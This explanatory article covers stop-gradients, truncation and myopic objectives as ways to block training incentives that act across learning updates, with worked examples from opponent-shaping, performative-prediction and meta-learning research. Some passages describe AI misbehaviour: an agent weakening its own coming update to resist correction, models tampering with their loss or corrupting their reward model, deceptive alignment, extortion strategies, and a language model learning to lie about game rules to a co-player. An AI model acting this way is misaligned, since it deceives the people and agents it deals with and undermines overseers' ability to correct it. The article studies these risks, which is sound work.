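# Stop-gradients, truncation and myopic objectives: blocking incentives across learning updates

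## How training can reward behaviour for its effect on later updates

A machine learning model is trained over many rounds. In each round, the model produces something, and the training algorithm scores the result and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. A model's behaviour in one round can affect its score in a later one by changing the data it will encounter, the behaviour of another learner, or the standards of a second model that grades it. Some researchers design training to reward such effects. Others try to block them, mainly with stop-gradients, truncation and myopic objectives. Stop-gradients switch off part of the calculation of how one quantity affects another. Truncation limits how many steps that calculation follows. Myopic objectives credit an action only with reward that arrives soon after it.

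### The parts of a training run

The numbers inside a model are its parameters, written θ below. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model did. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved a little. An update is one change to the parameters, usually a small step meant to lower the loss.

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy: a rule that turns an observation into probabilities for the possible actions. Each action earns a reward, a number that training tries to make large. Training could credit an action with its own reward and nothing else, but more often it uses a return, which adds up the rewards from that moment on and shrinks each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

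G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's textbook overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), interprets the discount factor γ as assuming a 1 − γ chance that the interaction ends at the next step. When γ = 0, the agent is completely myopic and tries to maximise only its immediate reward.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a small example in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that shows why this choice matters. Each day an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Suppose the model is updated between days, so the agent that receives the 10 points is a slightly different model from the one that gave up 1. An agent that gives every day earns 10 points a day from the second day on, while one that takes every day earns 1 point a day.

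For the same agent in the same game, whether training favours taking or giving depends on which days' rewards the return includes. If the return stops at the end of the day, taking is worth 1 and giving is worth 0. If the return continues into later days, giving is worth 10γ, which is more than taking whenever γ is above 0.1.

### Splitting the derivative

Often the thing that carries an effect from one round to the next is itself a learner. Write the model's performance after an update as J(θ, φ'(θ)), where φ' stands for the new parameters of whatever has learned from the model's behaviour. That could be a co-player (another learner in the same game), a reward model (a learned model that scores outputs), or the trained model's own later self. The model's parameters θ now enter twice, and the chain rule of calculus gives a derivative with two terms:

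dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ') × (dφ'/dθ)

The direct term, ∂J/∂θ, measures how performance changes when the model behaves slightly differently and φ' stays fixed. The rest of the gradient is the update term, which multiplies the effect of the model's behaviour on φ' by the effect of φ' on performance. Keeping the update term creates a cross-update incentive, meaning training pressure to act now in a way that raises performance after a later update.

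To put numbers on it, add a paymaster to Carlsmith's game. The agent's only parameter is p, the probability that it gives. The paymaster keeps an estimate φ of how often the agent gives, and each day pays it 10φ points whatever it does that day. Overnight the estimate moves halfway towards the truth, so φ' = φ + 0.5(p − φ). The agent's expected reward the next day is J = (1 − p) + 10φ', and the slope of J with respect to p comes out as follows:

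- Whole derivative: −1 + 10 × 0.5 = +4
- Stop-gradient on φ': −1 + 0 = −1

The whole derivative pushes the agent towards giving. The cut one pushes it towards taking.

A stop-gradient does this without changing any value. The documentation of JAX, a widely used numerical library, defines its version as a function that returns its input unchanged while differentiation treats the result as a constant. So if p and φ both start at 0.2, J is 2.8 with or without the cut. Following the whole derivative to p = 0.3 raises φ' to 0.25 and J to 3.2, while following the cut derivative to p = 0.1 lowers φ' to 0.15 and J to 2.4. The agent's score falls in the second case because it still influences the paymaster as strongly as before, but training no longer pushes it to use that influence.

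The result also depends on how fast the paymaster learns. If the estimate moved by a twentieth each night instead of a half, the whole derivative would be −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and even an algorithm with no stop-gradient would favour taking if it looked only one update ahead. Over many nights the estimate would still catch up with p, and giving would earn more than taking. The number of updates included in the calculation can therefore change the derivative's sign, which makes truncation a design choice alongside stop-gradients.

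Statisticians make the same distinction in performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, separates two targets. Parameters are performatively stable if they give the lowest loss on the data they bring about, with that data taken as given. They are performatively optimal if they give the lowest loss when their effect on the data is also counted. In the paymaster's game, the stable policy is never to give, which earns 1 point a day once the estimate has caught up, and the optimal policy is always to give, which earns 10. The survey notes that the stable point approximates the optimal one under certain assumptions, but in this game the two are opposite extremes, and a stop-gradient leads to the stable one, which scores lower. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization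 Problems* (2026) presents an algorithm that aims for the optimum instead. It estimates the ordinary gradient from data collected under the current parameters, estimates the indirect effect through the shift in the data, and follows both.

### Sampled rewards get around the cut

Many reinforcement learning algorithms never compute the derivative that a stop-gradient removes. A policy gradient method lets the agent act, observes the return, and raises the probability of the action in proportion to that return. If the return for Monday's choice includes Tuesday's payment, the method trains the agent to give, even though no derivative passes through the paymaster.

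In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model for the effect of its output on its own next update. The model writes a "self-edit", a set of training data for that update, sometimes with settings such as the learning rate. Their system, SEAL, applies the edit, tests the updated model on a task, and rewards the original model if the edit helped. The reward depends on the model's parameters through both the edit the model writes and the starting weights to which the edit is applied. The system cannot differentiate the reward, so Zweiger and colleagues treat it as fixed, which amounts to a stop-gradient. This drops the dependence on the starting weights but keeps all of the dependence on the edit, because training still makes successful edits more likely. After this training, accuracy on questions about a passage that the updated model could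 no longer see rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. On a small set of visual puzzles, edits from the trained model succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% for edits written without that training.

So finding a stop-gradient in what looks like the right place in the code is only weak evidence that the cross-update incentive is gone. A reviewer also has to check which rewards the algorithm adds up and when they arrived.

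### Two meanings of "episode"

Practitioners usually answer that question with the episode, the unit at the end of which they give reward, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode and warns that it does not by itself determine the model's incentives. Those depend on the incentivised episode, which is the span of time after an action that training actively punishes the model for failing to optimise. It extends as far as the consequences that causally affect the gradients. If a training run starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July, its incentivised episode is at most six months, because nothing later can affect the gradients, and it may be far shorter.

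In the +1/+10 game the intuitive episode is a day. Whether it is also the incentivised episode depends on the algorithm. With plain policy gradients it is, because training reinforces taking even though giving leads to more reward later. The agent chooses between 10 and 11 points on a morning after a gift, and between 0 and 1 on any other morning. Taking always earns one more point that day, so the update makes it more likely. The update doesn't reinforce the earlier policy for the 10 points that its gift produced.

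Carlsmith still has a doubt about the case where the agent cannot tell which kind of morning it is and updates are stronger when reward beats expectations. Good mornings would then produce big updates, which might favour policies that tend to arrive at good mornings. A short calculation removes most of this worry. The gift of 10 arrives before the agent acts, so it multiplies the update by the same amount whichever action the agent picks. Giving happens with probability p and pushes p up by 10 × 1/p, while taking happens with probability 1 − p and pushes p down by 10 × 1/(1 − p). The average push is 10 − 10 = 0. The gift does add noise, which can still shift p in either direction during a short run.

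Other algorithms lack this cancellation. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value. If an agent has recently been giving, its "give" actions will tend to fall on days when a gift has just arrived, so its estimate for giving includes reward that the previous day's choice produced. This is how a Q-learner with γ = 0 came to cooperate with its future self in some of the runs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020).

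An outer loop, a slower process that selects or tunes whole learners, can also lengthen the incentivised episode. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, with updates along the way. The designer then keeps the agent that did best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to be stronger in the final one would be more likely to be kept, even if each update depended only on the game just played. Researchers who try several algorithms and keep the best one run a weak version of this loop. Carlsmith expects such selection to be much weaker than gradient descent in many cases. That seems right when a researcher chooses among a handful of runs, but less obviously right for an automated loop that copies winners every few steps.

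Carlsmith's definition of the incentivised episode deliberately excludes consequences that affect training only because someone predicted them. Suppose a supervisor foresees on Monday that a gift will produce 10 points on Tuesday, and rewards the agent for it immediately. Training now favours giving, but the gradient responded to the forecast, not to the points themselves. Carlsmith notes that such rewards are one way to train a model with long-range aims using short episodes. A designer who cuts off later consequences may therefore still get farsighted behaviour, provided that someone other than the agent makes the forecast.

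### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

Krueger and colleagues define terms for describing how the cuts affect an incentive. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

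In Carlsmith's game, the incentive to give is present however the agent is trained, because agents that give earn more over the run. Only removing the gift would remove the incentive. A policy gradient with a one-day return hides it, while extending the return across the update, with γ above 0.1, reveals it. An agent may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the agent is too small, has trained too briefly or was unlucky. This makes it hard to tell from a finished model whether the incentive was hidden. An agent that takes every day may have trained under a hidden incentive or may not have found the better policy yet, and a larger model in the same set-up could behave differently.

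Researchers already hide incentives in ordinary supervised learning. Krueger and colleagues point out that a supervised learner would score better if it fitted itself to the test questions, so researchers keep those questions away from it. They also stress that hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour. A recommender system with no incentive to change its users' tastes may still change them by accident. It also has no incentive to hold their tastes fixed, which they count as an advantage because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

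### Reasons to cut the update term, and reasons to keep it

Recommender systems are the standard example used to argue for blocking incentives across learning updates. If a recommender's performance is measured by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve by learning what users like or by changing users so that they are easier to predict. Blocking the incentive to change users covers every form of manipulation at once, so the designer doesn't have to think of each one in order to penalise it.

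Training itself can also teach a model to interfere with its own correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that many partly learned goals give an AI reason to avoid further changes to its goals. Suppose the agent in the daily game could give up a point to weaken the coming update. If training also credits the agent with the reward it receives after that update, it will reinforce any such resistance that gains more reward than it gives up.

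However, many researchers want the update term. SEAL is designed to exploit it. A newer system in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) achieves the same end by selection. A model writes an edit to its own weights, and the procedure keeps the edit only if the edited model scores higher on a hidden evaluation than the model that wrote it. Over five generations, accuracy on that evaluation rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, and accuracy on separate test questions rose by 1.45 points. Opponent shaping, which trains a model to influence how a co-player's parameters change, keeps the term so that learners can reach cooperation they would otherwise miss.

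There is also a safety argument for keeping the part of the gradient that runs through later updates. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the reward model retrains on the policy's own outputs. They split the policy's gradient into the standard part and a "parameter-steering" part that runs through the reward model's next update. Ordinary training drops the steering part. The policy then exploits whatever the reward model overrates, and retraining on those outputs can entrench the error. They argue that restoring the steering part makes the policy discount outputs that the reward model currently overrates, and their correction prevented the collapse in toy environments and with a language model of about a billion parameters. However, their derivation also shows that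 an output earns a bonus if it pushes the reward model towards overrating it, so the steering part can reward either correcting or corrupting the reward model, depending on how that model learns.

### Where the idea came from

Stop-gradients were a routine programming device before alignment researchers borrowed the name. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) looked for safety properties that an overseer could check by inspecting a model, without trying every possible input. He described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it, and suggested implementing this as a stop-gradient that prevents optimisation outside that domain, an analogy he credited to Scott Garrabrant. Myopia appealed because an agent that gains nothing from defecting later has no reason to pretend to be cooperative during training.

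Hubinger's stop-gradient is a property of the trained model's own reasoning. His example is an agent that changes its beliefs to fit the world but does not change the world to fit its beliefs. A line of code in the training algorithm does not guarantee that a model will reason this way.

By the end of September, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2019) had applied the idea to the learning process in *Partial Agency*. A network's weights affect its loss through a legitimate channel, the quality of each prediction, and possibly through an illegitimate one, the effect of one answer on how easy a later question is. *Partial Agency* argues that ordinary supervised learning optimises only through the legitimate channel. Suppose part of the network slightly increases the loss on question 1 in a way that makes question 2 easy. The gradient on question 2 strengthens every part that helped to answer question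 2, including parts that did not add to the earlier loss, while the gradient on question 1 weakens the part that did. The parts that benefit without adding to the loss therefore grow stronger, and the manipulative strategy tends to die out.

Demski called these intuitions very rough and acknowledged that manipulation could survive if the same part of the network did both jobs. Wei Dai objected in the replies that a capable model might tamper with the current answer's label or with the memory location that holds the loss. Ending the window at the update would not prevent this, because the tampering happens within a single step. The equivalent in the daily game would be an agent that gives nothing to the next day but still changes its own score for the current day to a million points.

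When behaviour affects results after an update, each of the paths below can let training reward the behaviour for those results. Blocking one path leaves the others open.

| Path | How the later result gets back | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through a co-player's update | The derivative includes the co-player's response to the model's behaviour | Whether the co-player's new parameters enter the calculation as constants |
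| Gradient through the model's own update | The derivative of later performance passes through the update step | How many updates the derivative follows |
| Return that spans updates | Reward from after an update counts towards an action from before it | Whether the last credited reward arrives before the next update |
| Reward model that keeps learning | The policy's outputs become training data for its own grader | Whether an output gets credit for scores that the retrained grader gives later |
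| Outer loop | Selection favours learners with good results after many updates | Which results decide the selection, and how many updates they cover |
| Stored value estimates | Averages of past reward mix in the effects of earlier actions | Whether an action can pick up credit for a reward that a previous action caused |

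## Cutting the gradient through another learner's update

Two models that learn in the same game train on each other's behaviour. If one starts to punish the other for an action, the other's next update will probably make that action rarer, and the first model may then get more reward. Whether training reinforces the punishment for that reason depends on how the designer handles the other model's update when training the first. Naive learning ignores the update, LookAhead predicts it but treats the prediction as a constant, and LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) differentiates through the predicted update.

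### The three update rules

Write θ for the learner's parameters, φ for the co-player's, J₁(θ, φ) for the learner's expected return and J₂(θ, φ) for the co-player's. A naive learner climbs its own return as if φ would never change:

θ ← θ + δ ∂J₁/∂θ

Here δ is the size of the step. If the co-player is naive too, its next step will be

Δφ = η ∂J₂/∂φ

where η is the co-player's learning rate. Because J₂ depends on θ, the co-player's step does too. LookAhead and LOLA handle that dependence differently:

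- LookAhead climbs J₁(θ, φ + stop(Δφ)), where stop() is a stop-gradient.
- LOLA climbs J₁(θ, φ + Δφ).

The two objectives have the same value for any θ. Only their derivatives differ.

To find LOLA's extra term, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, approximated the objective for a small co-player step:

J₁(θ, φ + Δφ) ≈ J₁(θ, φ) + Δφ · ∂J₁/∂φ

The last part is a product, and both of its factors depend on θ. The product rule therefore adds two terms to the naive gradient. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, labels them "anticipate" and "shape":

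- Anticipate: Δφ · ∂²J₁/∂θ∂φ
- Shape: η (∂²J₂/∂θ∂φ) · ∂J₁/∂φ

The shaping term is the update term from the paymaster's game, written out for a co-player that takes one naive step. It creates the cross-update incentive.

A stop-gradient on Δφ removes the shaping term and leaves the anticipation term, which gives LookAhead. In the original LOLA, Foerster and colleagues put the stop-gradient on the other factor, ∂J₁/∂φ, because they wanted to focus on shaping. This removes only the anticipation term, so the original LOLA still rewards influence over the co-player. Someone who finds a stop-gradient in the code therefore has to check which factor it covers.

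The LookAhead rule comes from a 2010 paper by Zhang and Lesser. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), Letcher, Foerster and colleagues named the rule and wrote it with the stop-gradient. They also put the anticipation term back into LOLA.

A designer can make learning more stable by having a learner anticipate its co-player's update, without rewarding it for steering the co-player. Letcher and colleagues describe a game in which one player controls x and wants xy to be small, while the other controls y and wants xy to be large. The only equilibrium is at zero. With step size α, each round of naive learning multiplies the players' squared distance from zero by 1 + α², so they spiral outwards forever. With LookAhead, the factor is 1 − α² + α⁴, which is below 1 for any α between 0 and 1, so they spiral in towards zero.

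### A game small enough to work by hand

The following game is an original illustration. The learner chooses a number x and receives −x²/2 + y. The co-player chooses y, receives xy − y²/2, and has a learning rate of 0.5. The learner's payoff falls as x moves away from zero and rises with y. The co-player's payoff is highest when y equals x. Its gradient is x − y, so each update moves y halfway to x.

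A naive learner's payoff has slope −x, so it settles at x = 0. LookAhead does gradient ascent on −x²/2 + y + stop(0.5(x − y)). The learner's payoff contains no product of x and y, so the anticipation term is zero, the slope is still −x, and LookAhead also settles at x = 0. LOLA has no stop-gradient, so its slope is −x + 0.5 and it settles at x = 0.5. In each case y eventually converges to x, so the learner's long-run payoff is x − x²/2, which is 0 for naive learning and LookAhead and 0.375 for LOLA.

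Suppose the learner differentiates through K of the co-player's steps. After K steps, the gap between y and x is 0.5^K times its initial size, so the derivative of the co-player's position y with respect to x is 1 − 0.5^K, and the learner settles at x = 1 − 0.5^K.

| Co-player steps in the derivative (K) | Learner settles at x | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.469 |
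| 3 | 0.875 | 0.492 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.5 |

A longer truncation window K strengthens the incentive, and only K = 0 removes it. Here, a single step already brings three quarters of the available gain. The incentive also depends on how fast the co-player learns, so a short window keeps it weak only if the co-player is slow. For a general learning rate η, the learner settles at x = 1 − (1 − η)^K, so with η = 0.01 one step gives x = 0.01 and a hundred steps give about 0.63.

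With several steps, it is also easy to cut too little of the gradient. If K = 2 and the code puts a stop-gradient on either step alone, the other step still passes a slope of 0.5, and the learner settles at 0.5 instead of 0. The code needs either a stop-gradient on each step or a single one around the co-player's final parameters.

### The price of the cut in the prisoner's dilemma

In the x–y game, the cut leaves the learner 0.375 worse off. The best-known measurement of this effect comes from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Foerster and colleagues used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round, whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, players can support cooperation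 with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

Each policy in the experiment consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With so few parameters, Foerster and colleagues could calculate the expected return of an endless game exactly, using a discount factor of 0.96. They did 50 training runs with two naive learners and 50 with two LOLA learners. They then repeated the comparison with policy gradients estimated from sampled games.

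| Pair of learners | Tit-for-tat play | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 |

An average reward of −1.98 is almost complete mutual defection, so the 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of the naive pairs learned to cooperate. That would have raised the average to about −1.8. The measure probably counts partial matches to some extent, since an agent that always defects does what tit-for-tat would do whenever the other player has just defected. The rewards are safer to rely on, and a separate comparison in the same paper found nearly the same ones, −1.04 for two LOLA learners and −1.99 for two naive ones.

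These naive learners maximise returns over many rounds of a game, which is enough to make cooperation worthwhile against a partner that already retaliates. But at the start of training neither player retaliates reliably, so defecting earns more and both drift towards it. According to *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024), if a shaping learner defects more often after the other player defects, defection becomes less valuable to that player, who then learns to defect less. The shaping learner benefits only through the co-player's update, which naive learning does not account for.

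Letcher and colleagues came closest to testing the stop-gradient alone. Over 300 training runs of the same game, their LOLA learners mostly ended up playing tit-for-tat, while LookAhead learners mostly defected, as naive ones did. The two rules differ only in that LOLA differentiates through Δφ and LookAhead does not, so anticipating the co-player's step did not help unless the learner also differentiated through it.

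A learner also does worse if its designer is the only one to cut the gradient. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA learner with a naive one, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive one −1.54. The naive learner did better than it would have with another naive learner (−1.99), but with either partner it would have scored higher by switching to LOLA.

Hutter shows a similar weakness in a bargaining game. A proposer either splits $10 equally or keeps eight dollars and offers two. The responder can reject the unequal offer, but then both get nothing. Two dollars is better than nothing, so a naive responder's gradient always points towards accepting. A LOLA responder that assumes a high enough learning rate for the proposer sometimes learns to reject more often, because rejection pushes the proposer towards the equal split.

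LOLA's advantage shrinks when the learner has less information about its co-player. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid and earn a point for any coin they take, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but that share fell to about 60% when they had to infer the co-player's parameters from its behaviour.

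Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, found that when the assumed learning rate was low, every algorithm they tried in the prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection. An update can include a shaping term that is too weak to change the result.

### Exploitation

Shaping helped both players in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can also hurt the co-player. If we subtract x² from the co-player's payoff in the x–y game, the slope of that payoff in y is unchanged, so the co-player learns exactly as before. The learner's update is also unchanged, because the shaping term contains the slope of the co-player's payoff in φ and not its level. LOLA still settles at x = 0.5 and earns 0.375, but the co-player now loses 0.125 from this instead of gaining 0.125.

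Experiments have produced the harmful version. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results, describes how agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, discovered extortion strategies that human theorists had identified only recently. Under these strategies, the co-player does better by giving in, but the extorter keeps the larger share of the gain. Language models can do something similar when their returns extend over a co-player's updates. In one repeated game in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the shaping agent averaged 2.98 and held its opponent to 1.01.

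### Arrogance and missed equilibria

Shaping can also hurt the learners that do it. Letcher and colleagues show this with two riders on a tandem who face in opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. Each rider loses (x + y)² when their efforts conflict, and each finds it easier to pedal forwards, so their payoffs are −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y. Naive learners settle at points where x + y = 1, and their payoffs there sum to zero. All of these points are stable fixed points, which roughly means that no player's own gradient pushes it away and small disturbances don't grow.

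LOLA cannot stay at any of them. The shaping term for each rider is 4η(x + y), which at x + y = 1 and η = 0.1 is a push of 0.4 towards pedalling harder. The term is based on the assumption that if one rider pushes, the other will learn to ease off. Both updates contain the same term, so neither rider eases off. They settle only when x + y reaches 4/3, where each loses 4/9 on average. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant", and LOLA had the same average loss in their experiments.

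Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), uses a partial stop-gradient. It multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. Setting p = 0 gives LookAhead, and p = 1 gives LOLA. SOS lowers p when the shaping term would pull the update against LookAhead's direction, and shrinks it towards zero when the players' naive gradients become small. SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA, and in the tandem game it reached the points that LOLA missed.

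Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS can converge only to points where every player's naive gradient is zero. In the x–y game, the only such point is x = 0, so if SOS converges, it ends up where the fully cut learner does and gives up the whole gain of 0.375. SOS can still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium of that game. Shaping during training helps the players reach it, and the shaping term can then fade without undoing the result. A partial stop-gradient therefore prevents the cross-update incentive from holding players at a point they would otherwise leave, but the incentive can still influence which equilibrium they reach.

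One explanation for the arrogance was that, when two LOLA learners play each other, each wrongly models the other as naive. Willi and colleagues tested this with Consistent LOLA (COLA), which trains neural networks to produce a pair of updates that each correctly take the other into account, but the arrogance remained. They prove that in the tandem game no consistent pair of linear update rules preserves more than one of the infinitely many stable fixed points. Modelling the co-player better therefore doesn't seem to substitute for weakening or cutting the shaping term.

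The same paper corrects an earlier claim that a simplified form of competitive gradient descent is the same as LOLA. Willi and colleagues prove that the simplified form is the same as LookAhead, so it has no shaping term.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Hutter found that two learners that try to shape each other can both drive straight on and crash. In the version that Willi and colleagues ran, LOLA at high assumed learning rates crashed when it used the small-step approximation and swerved when it used the exact derivative.

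These failures would be a good reason for all designers to cut or limit shaping together, but they do not give any one designer a reason to do it alone. Hutter simulated LOLA against SOS in the tandem game. Two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, yet LOLA did better than SOS against either opponent. The designers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose an algorithm, and Hutter expects that in a competitive setting they will choose LOLA unless they coordinate.

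### From LOLA to larger models

LOLA's results come mostly from tiny policies, and it has trouble with larger ones. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA often learned unconditional defection in the prisoner's dilemma when the policies were neural networks. One cause is that LOLA's update depends on how the parameters represent a policy as well as on what the policy does. When Zhao and colleagues rewrote the simple policy's five parameters in an equivalent form, LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. Their method, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters, and it learned to reciprocate more reliably. So a network that defects may still have trained with the full shaping term.

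Differentiating through even a few of a co-player's update steps is also slow and memory-intensive, because the steps have to be differentiated one after another with the whole calculation held in memory. Aghajohari and colleagues avoided this in LOQA by no longer modelling the co-player's update. They assume instead that the co-player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the return it can expect from that action. The learner's behaviour affects those returns, and therefore the assumed probabilities, so the derivative passes through Q. On the Coin Game, LOQA trained in two hours and POLA in eight. LOQA's calculation contains no Δφ, so a designer who wanted to cut the incentive would have to put the stop-gradient on the co-player's estimated returns.

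Advantage Alignment removes even that derivative. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from LOQA's assumption and turn the shaping term into a correction to the learner's advantage. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that situation, and an ordinary policy gradient makes actions with positive advantages more likely. At time t, the corrected advantage is

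A* = A₁(t) + βγ × P × A₂(t)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, β sets the strength of the shaping, and P is a discounted sum of the learner's own past advantages. When the interaction has gone well for the learner, P is positive, and training favours actions that help the co-player. When it has gone badly, P is negative, and training favours actions that hurt the co-player.

Suppose a generous action lowers the learner's return by 0.5 and raises the co-player's by 1, and let βγ = 0.5. If P = 2, the corrected advantage is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, so training makes the action more likely. If P = −2, it is −1.5 and training makes the action less likely, so overall the learner's behavior is something close to tit-for-tat.

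Every quantity in the correction is an ordinary number that multiplies the usual policy gradient. No derivative passes through the co-player, so a stop-gradient would have no effect. Removing the term requires setting β to zero. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update takes a closely related form under a condition on how the co-player's parameters represent its policy. They also prove that the correction vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its policy alone.

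### Language models and other recent tests

Advantage Alignment needs no second derivatives, so it can train language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first applied standard reinforcement learning to open models from several families, using a prisoner's dilemma with disguised labels and two games about dividing items. The models lost whatever cooperative habits they had from their earlier training. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than a purely greedy player would, then drifted towards greedy play. The other two games also ended in greedy play.

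Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters with Advantage Alignment, and separately set β to zero while keeping everything else. The comparison is the language-model counterpart of LOLA against LookAhead:

| Game | With the shaping term | With β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.96 | 1.0 |
| Dividing items without messages | 111.4 | 83.5 |
| Dividing coins with messages | 41.3 | 29.0 |

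The figures are average rewards, and all the runs with β = 0 became greedy. The method isn't yet dependable. In the main experiments, two of eight training runs with shaping also ended in greedy play, and transferring the settings to a different model, Olmo, failed in all three runs. When the Qwen model trained only against its current self instead of a mix of current and earlier versions, its reward in the game without messages fell to 82.7, close to the level of greedy play.

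The same experiments show that cutting the update term doesn't make a model harmless to its co-players. Piche and colleagues trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. In the coin game, each player's hand in rock-paper-scissors determines how much it values the coins. The trained model learned to misstate which hand wins, and the larger model accepted the false claim and gave up coins. Because the co-player never updated, the trained model couldn't shape its learning. The incentive to deceive came entirely from reward within the game, which a stop-gradient on the co-player's update doesn't change. When the frozen co-player was a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new model learned to cooperate instead.

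Advantage Alignment is not entirely benign either. In the game without messages, its agents earned 134 against partners that always cooperated, while those partners earned about 103.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applied the method to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. Agents trained with it produced the highest total wealth in the market, ahead of standard agents with and without rewards for environmental responsibility. However, the simulation's original settings created little conflict between private and collective interest, and the advantage appeared after Duque and colleagues multiplied the effectiveness of spending on climate mitigation by 70.

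With the newer methods, a designer who wants to block shaping needs to check what data the learner's update uses, rather than which derivatives it takes. Advantage Alignment needs the co-player's advantages during training, so an obvious precaution is to keep the co-player's rewards out of the learner's update, but that may not be enough. Aghajohari and colleagues note that LOQA can use the learner's own estimate of the co-player's values instead of the true ones, and LOLA still produced some cooperation in the Coin Game when it had to infer the co-player's parameters by watching it play.

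## Truncating the gradient through the model's own later updates

A model can affect its own later performance without any co-player, because each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Meta-learning deliberately uses this by training a model's parameters for how well the model performs after further updates, so that a little extra training on a new task improves performance a lot. A designer who wants to avoid training for later performance might apply the stop-gradient that turns LOLA into LookAhead to the model's own update. That reduces the computation needed for training, but it can leave the incentive in place, because the updated parameters are the old parameters plus a step.

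### The gradient of MAML

The standard example is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). MAML looks for starting parameters θ from which one or a few updates produce a good model for any task in a family, such as telling apart five kinds of object from one labelled photograph of each. Every task supplies two sets of examples, A and B. An inner loop updates the model on A with step size α:

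θ' = θ − α∇L_A(θ)

An outer loop then changes θ to lower L_B(θ'), the updated model's loss on B, which the inner loop did not use. The chain rule gives the outer gradient:

dL_B(θ')/dθ = (I − αH_A) ∇L_B(θ')

The last factor is the gradient of the loss on B at the updated parameters. The bracket converts it into a gradient for the starting parameters. It contains the identity matrix I because a small change in the starting parameters would change the updated parameters by the same amount if the step stayed the same. But the step also changes slightly, and H_A, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on A, accounts for that.

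First-order MAML drops H_A and uses ∇L_B(θ') alone. In code, this is a stop-gradient on the step:

θ' = θ − stop(α∇L_A(θ))

Finn and colleagues measured a speed-up of roughly 33% from leaving out the second derivatives.

### Following the gradient back through many updates

If the model takes N updates before the outer loop scores it, the full gradient contains one such bracket for each of them. An algorithm computes it as follows:

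1. Run N updates from θ₀, and store what is needed to reconstruct each one.
2. Compute the loss at θ_N and its gradient there.
3. Multiply that gradient by the bracket for the last update. The result is the gradient with respect to θ_{N−1}. Software can compute this product without ever writing out the matrix H.
4. Repeat for the update before that, and so on back to θ₀.

Truncated backpropagation stops after K of these multiplications. What it discards depends on what the designer is training. For starting parameters, the algorithm can use the result of the last multiplication, unchanged, as the gradient for θ₀, and first-order MAML is the case K = 0. A learning rate acts at every update, so its full gradient is a sum with one term per update, and truncation keeps only the terms from the last K updates.

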